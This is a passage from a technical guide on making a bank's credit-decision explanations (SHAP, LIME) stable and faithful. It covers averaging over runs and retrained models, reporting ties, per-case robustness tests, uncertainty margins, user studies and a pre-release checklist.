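The bank has to estimate σ from its own runs. It should calculate the gap in each run and measure how much the gaps vary, because errors in different features' scores can be linked. For instance, SHAP's scores add up to the model's output, so an error that raises one score has to lower others.

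Four runs take four times as much computing as one. The bank could instead use that computing for a single run with more samples or background rows, which also reduces variation, but it can only measure how much variation is left by repeating runs.

### Averaging over retrained models

In Caraker and colleagues' simulation, averaging over 25 retrained models cut the rate at which correlated features changed order to 3–4%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model didn't reduce the rate, so rerunning the explainer on one model doesn't prevent the reasons from changing when the bank retrains it. The paper's summary gives a rate below 1%, which this comparison doesn't support.

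Training 25 models can take a lot of computation. Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with five and increasing to 10 and then 25 only if the order of some features remains in doubt. They estimate from a survey of 37 data sets that this would take about 12 models on average. They call the procedure a heuristic because testing again after each addition makes it more likely that a difference will look real by chance.

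A quick check for unstable feature rankings needs only one boosted-tree model and compares how often its trees use each feature. On breast cancer data, 46 of the 49 feature pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of all unstable pairs. On data sets with many features, only 48% to 67% of its warnings were correct. A warning is therefore a reason to investigate, but a ranking can be unstable without one.

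### Reporting ties

If more runs can't separate two features, the bank can report a tie. Caraker and colleagues divide the average gap by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. After four runs in the example, any measured gap below 0.055 would count as a tie, including one of 0.05.

The cut-off of 1.96 is too lenient when there are few runs, because the standard error is then a rough estimate. With five runs, two equally important features would appear to differ about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A cut-off of 2.78 would correct this.

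Passing the test also gives little assurance about any single model. According to the paper, once the ratio reaches 1.96, a pair changes order at a rate of at most 2.5%, plus a correction. But the paper's formula for single models gives a rate of 19% at that ratio when the test used five models, and 35% when it used 25. A bank can therefore be fairly confident about the average order even when many individual models reverse it.

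Identifying ties is most useful at the letter's cut-off. If the third and fourth reasons tie, the bank can list both instead of choosing one arbitrarily. Ties can also form chains. If three features score 0.30, 0.26 and 0.22 and the smallest reliable gap is 0.055, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first scores reliably higher than the third. The letter can list all three in no particular order. Listing every tied reason doesn't help the applicant with five nearly equal scores, since the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be useful.

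A stricter version ranks two features only if the confidence intervals of their scores don't overlap. In the same simulation, this reduced changes of order to between 0.2% and 3.1%, but it ranked only about 55% of the pairs. These experiments involved no users, so they can't show whether applicants understand a tie or find an unranked list less helpful.

### Checking explanations case by case

Averages can hide individual explanations that are still unreliable. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, propose a test for each case:

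1. Make 100 copies of the case and move their values slightly towards those of a typical similar case, so that the copies still resemble real data.
2. Discard any copies that change the model's prediction.
3. Explain the original and each remaining copy with three attribution methods for neural networks, and merge the three results into one ranking.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the original's ranking and each copy's, and average the results to get a robustness score.
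5. Predict the score from the scores of similar cases tested earlier.

With the default threshold of 0.80, an explanation counts as robust if both its own score and the predicted score reach the threshold. It counts as uncertain if only its own score reaches the threshold, and as not robust if its own score falls short. The table shows the results for five of the eight data sets.

| Data set | Robust | Uncertain | Not robust |
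|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 62.8% | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| Bank marketing | 65.2% | 7.1% | 27.7% |
| Adult (income) | 63.4% | 7.1% | 29.5% |
| White wine | 7.5% | 26.5% | 66.0% |
| Mushrooms | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

On the credit data, a lender would withhold 37% of explanations if it withheld all those not labelled robust, or 28% if it withheld only those in the last column.

#### Choosing the threshold

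A higher threshold filters out more unstable explanations, but also more explanations that would have been useful. Vascotto and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold for each data set from the curve that shows how the share of robust explanations falls as the threshold rises. This avoids rejecting nearly every explanation for the mushroom data, but lowering the threshold doesn't make those explanations more stable. The method also doesn't account for how much harm an unstable explanation would do.

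The threshold should instead depend on what users see. With ten features, the first and fifth reasons could swap places in every copy, and the explanation would still pass with a score of 0.81. A bank that lists three reasons would do better to set a limit on how often the top three change.

#### Whether the score works

Vascotto and colleagues had no right answers to compare the scores with, so they trained three networks on each data set and checked whether the networks disagreed more often on cases whose explanations had low scores. On the credit data, the networks disagreed on 44% of cases with scores below 0.80 and 18% of the others. On data about types of bean, the two rates were almost the same (4.4% and 4.7%).

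In the seven data sets where the comparison was possible, between 48% and 73% of the time a case on which the networks agreed had a higher score than one on which they disagreed. Guessing would give 50%. Disagreement about predictions is also only indirect evidence about whether explanations are accurate. Three networks can make different decisions about an applicant near the approval threshold, and the explanation of each decision can still be accurate.

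#### Costs and consequences

The test needs about 300 extra attributions per case. This is feasible with the fast methods that Vascotto and colleagues used, which work backwards through the network. SHAP took ten seconds per explanation in one of Hwang and colleagues' configurations, and at that speed explaining 100 copies would take about 17 minutes.

If an explanation is unreliable, a bank can hide it from its loan officers, but it may still have to give reasons in a refusal letter. It could rerun the explainer with more samples or ask an employee to establish the reasons. It should also compare how often explanations fail for different groups of applicants, since one group might otherwise receive reasons less often.

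Vascotto and colleagues evaluated their test on data sets but not with users. Loan officers might take the absence of a warning as proof that an explanation is right, although the test measures only the explanation's stability. They might also reject good advice because of a warning that concerns only the explanation.

### Showing the uncertainty

A bank could print a doubtful score with a margin, such as 0.22 ± 0.04, instead of withholding it. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021), in *Show or Suppress?*, tested such margins with people who acted as quality inspectors for a winery. Participants used a model based on five chemical properties to help them estimate each wine's quality from 0 to 100, and they accepted wines that scored above 50. The uncertainty came from the input readings for alcohol and vinegar taint, not from the explainer's random choices.

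The study compared five displays, and each participant used two of them, judging 15 wines with each. One display had no attributions, and another gave ordinary attributions. A third added an uncertainty margin to each attribution, a fourth suppressed the uncertain features, and a fifth combined suppression with margins for the remaining uncertainty.

To suppress uncertain features, the researchers added a penalty to LIME's fit:

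$$\lambda\sum_i(\sigma_i w_i)^2$$

where w is a feature's weight in the linear model, σ is the uncertainty of its reading, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fit then gives uncertain features smaller weights and moves some of their influence to other features. In one example, alcohol's score fell from 2.5 to 1.3, while the score for sulphites rose from 0.9 to 1.4.

The results below come from 131 people. The trust scale runs from −3 to 3, and "no clear change" means no significant difference from ordinary attributions.

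| Display | Seconds per wine | Trust | Correct decisions out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attributions | 15.3 | 1.35 | 12.6 |
| Margins shown | 18.3 | No clear change | 12.0 |
| Uncertain features suppressed | No clear change | 1.92 | 13.9 |
| Suppressed, with margins | No clear change | 1.87 | 13.6 |

Margins made people about 20% slower without clearly changing their trust or the number of correct decisions. Suppression raised trust, and suppression without margins also significantly increased correct decisions. But the model's predictions were on the correct side of the 50-point threshold for every wine, so anything that made people follow the model more would have improved their decisions. Wang, Zhang and Lim expect suppression to produce misplaced trust when predictions are wrong, but they did not test this.

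Suppression can also make an explanation less faithful. For one wine, it changed alcohol's score from −6.1 to −0.1, even though the model relied on alcohol as much as before. Participants could switch to the original scores, but a letter wouldn't offer that option. Wang, Zhang and Lim also describe training the model itself to depend less on uncertain readings. An explanation that gives those readings less weight can then be faithful, but some of the model's predictions will change.

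#### How people read the margins

In separate interviews with 12 people, many found that margins helped them understand where the uncertainty in the prediction came from. Others interpreted the margins to suit themselves. One person saw a score of −0.1 ± 1.0 for vinegar taint but thought the score should be positive, so she added 1 to her estimate of the wine's quality. Another found the margins helpful but trusted the system less because of them.

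People's tolerance of uncertainty also seemed to matter. When shown margins, people who tolerated uncertainty well gave estimates that were on average 2.1 points from the model's, compared with 3.6 points for those who tolerated it less. This analysis was exploratory and based on a short questionnaire.

The results may not apply to everyone who receives a refusal letter. Of the 270 people who attempted the online survey, only 147 passed a quiz on the task and display and finished the survey. In an earlier pilot, many people struggled with charts showing the full spread of each score, so the researchers replaced these with plain numbers. A bank should expect some applicants to misunderstand even a simple margin.

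### Showing explanations that conflict

A display can also show that different explainers disagree. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues tried their side-by-side display on the German Credit data and on weather data. Users judge agreement by eye, because the display doesn't calculate how much the explainers differ.

The additional detail creates new ways to misread the display. Larger squares mark ranges of values that appear in more of the model's rules, but those rules may apply to few cases. A large square can therefore mark a range that has little effect on predictions.

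Three specialists found the display useful, but in the used-car experiment, seeing that two verdicts disagreed did not change participants' decisions. Those verdicts were predictions, not attributions, so the result is only indirect evidence about explainers. For now, displays of disagreement are better suited to analysts who have time to investigate than to applicants.

### Why a steadier explanation can still be wrong

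Averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions in different runs. If every run makes the same mistake, so does the average. For independent runs, the expected squared error of an average score is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where b is the systematic error, σ is the standard deviation of the random error in a score, and n is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second term.

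Suppose the bank's model ignores the applicant's job, but the explainer's way of filling in missing values gives the job a score of 0.06 on average. If a single run has a standard error of 0.04, a typical 95% interval is 0.06 ± 0.08, which includes the correct value of zero. Averaging 16 runs reduces the standard error to 0.01 and narrows the interval to 0.06 ± 0.02, which excludes zero. The average is slightly closer to the correct value than a typical single run, but the narrower interval makes the bank more confident that the job affected the decision, even though the model ignored it.

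In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, explanations that used K-Means backgrounds barely changed between runs but usually differed from those based on the full training set. Applicants may trust a false reason more if they get it twice than if they get a different reason each time. The same could happen when several explainers agree because they all remove features in the same unrealistic way.

Margins calculated from reruns don't include systematic errors either, so the bank also has to test faithfulness directly.

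### A release check

Before release, the team should do four things:

1. Take a few hundred real cases and produce each explanation at least five times, with the same settings and wording that users will get. Repeat this after retraining the model. If the reasons change in none of 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate is probably below 1%.
2. Check the reasons against the model by varying each field across many applications, and run the same software on a simple model with a known rule.
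3. Report how often the reasons changed, how many explanations the system withheld, and whether either figure differed between groups. Also report the choices behind the scores. Sarpong and Commey list five: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the input is compared with, the path between the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity the method passes back through a network. Only some of these apply to any one explainer.
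4. Test the finished display, including any ties, margins or warnings, on the people who will use it. Give them both right and wrong advice, and compare the display with a placebo and with no explanation.

The team should set its limits before seeing the results and stop the release if any of the following happens:

- The reasons that users see change more often than the limit allows.
- The system gives a reason based on a field that never affects the model's output.
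- The user test can't rule out that the display increases acceptance of wrong advice by more than the agreed margin, even if users trust the system more or make more correct decisions overall.
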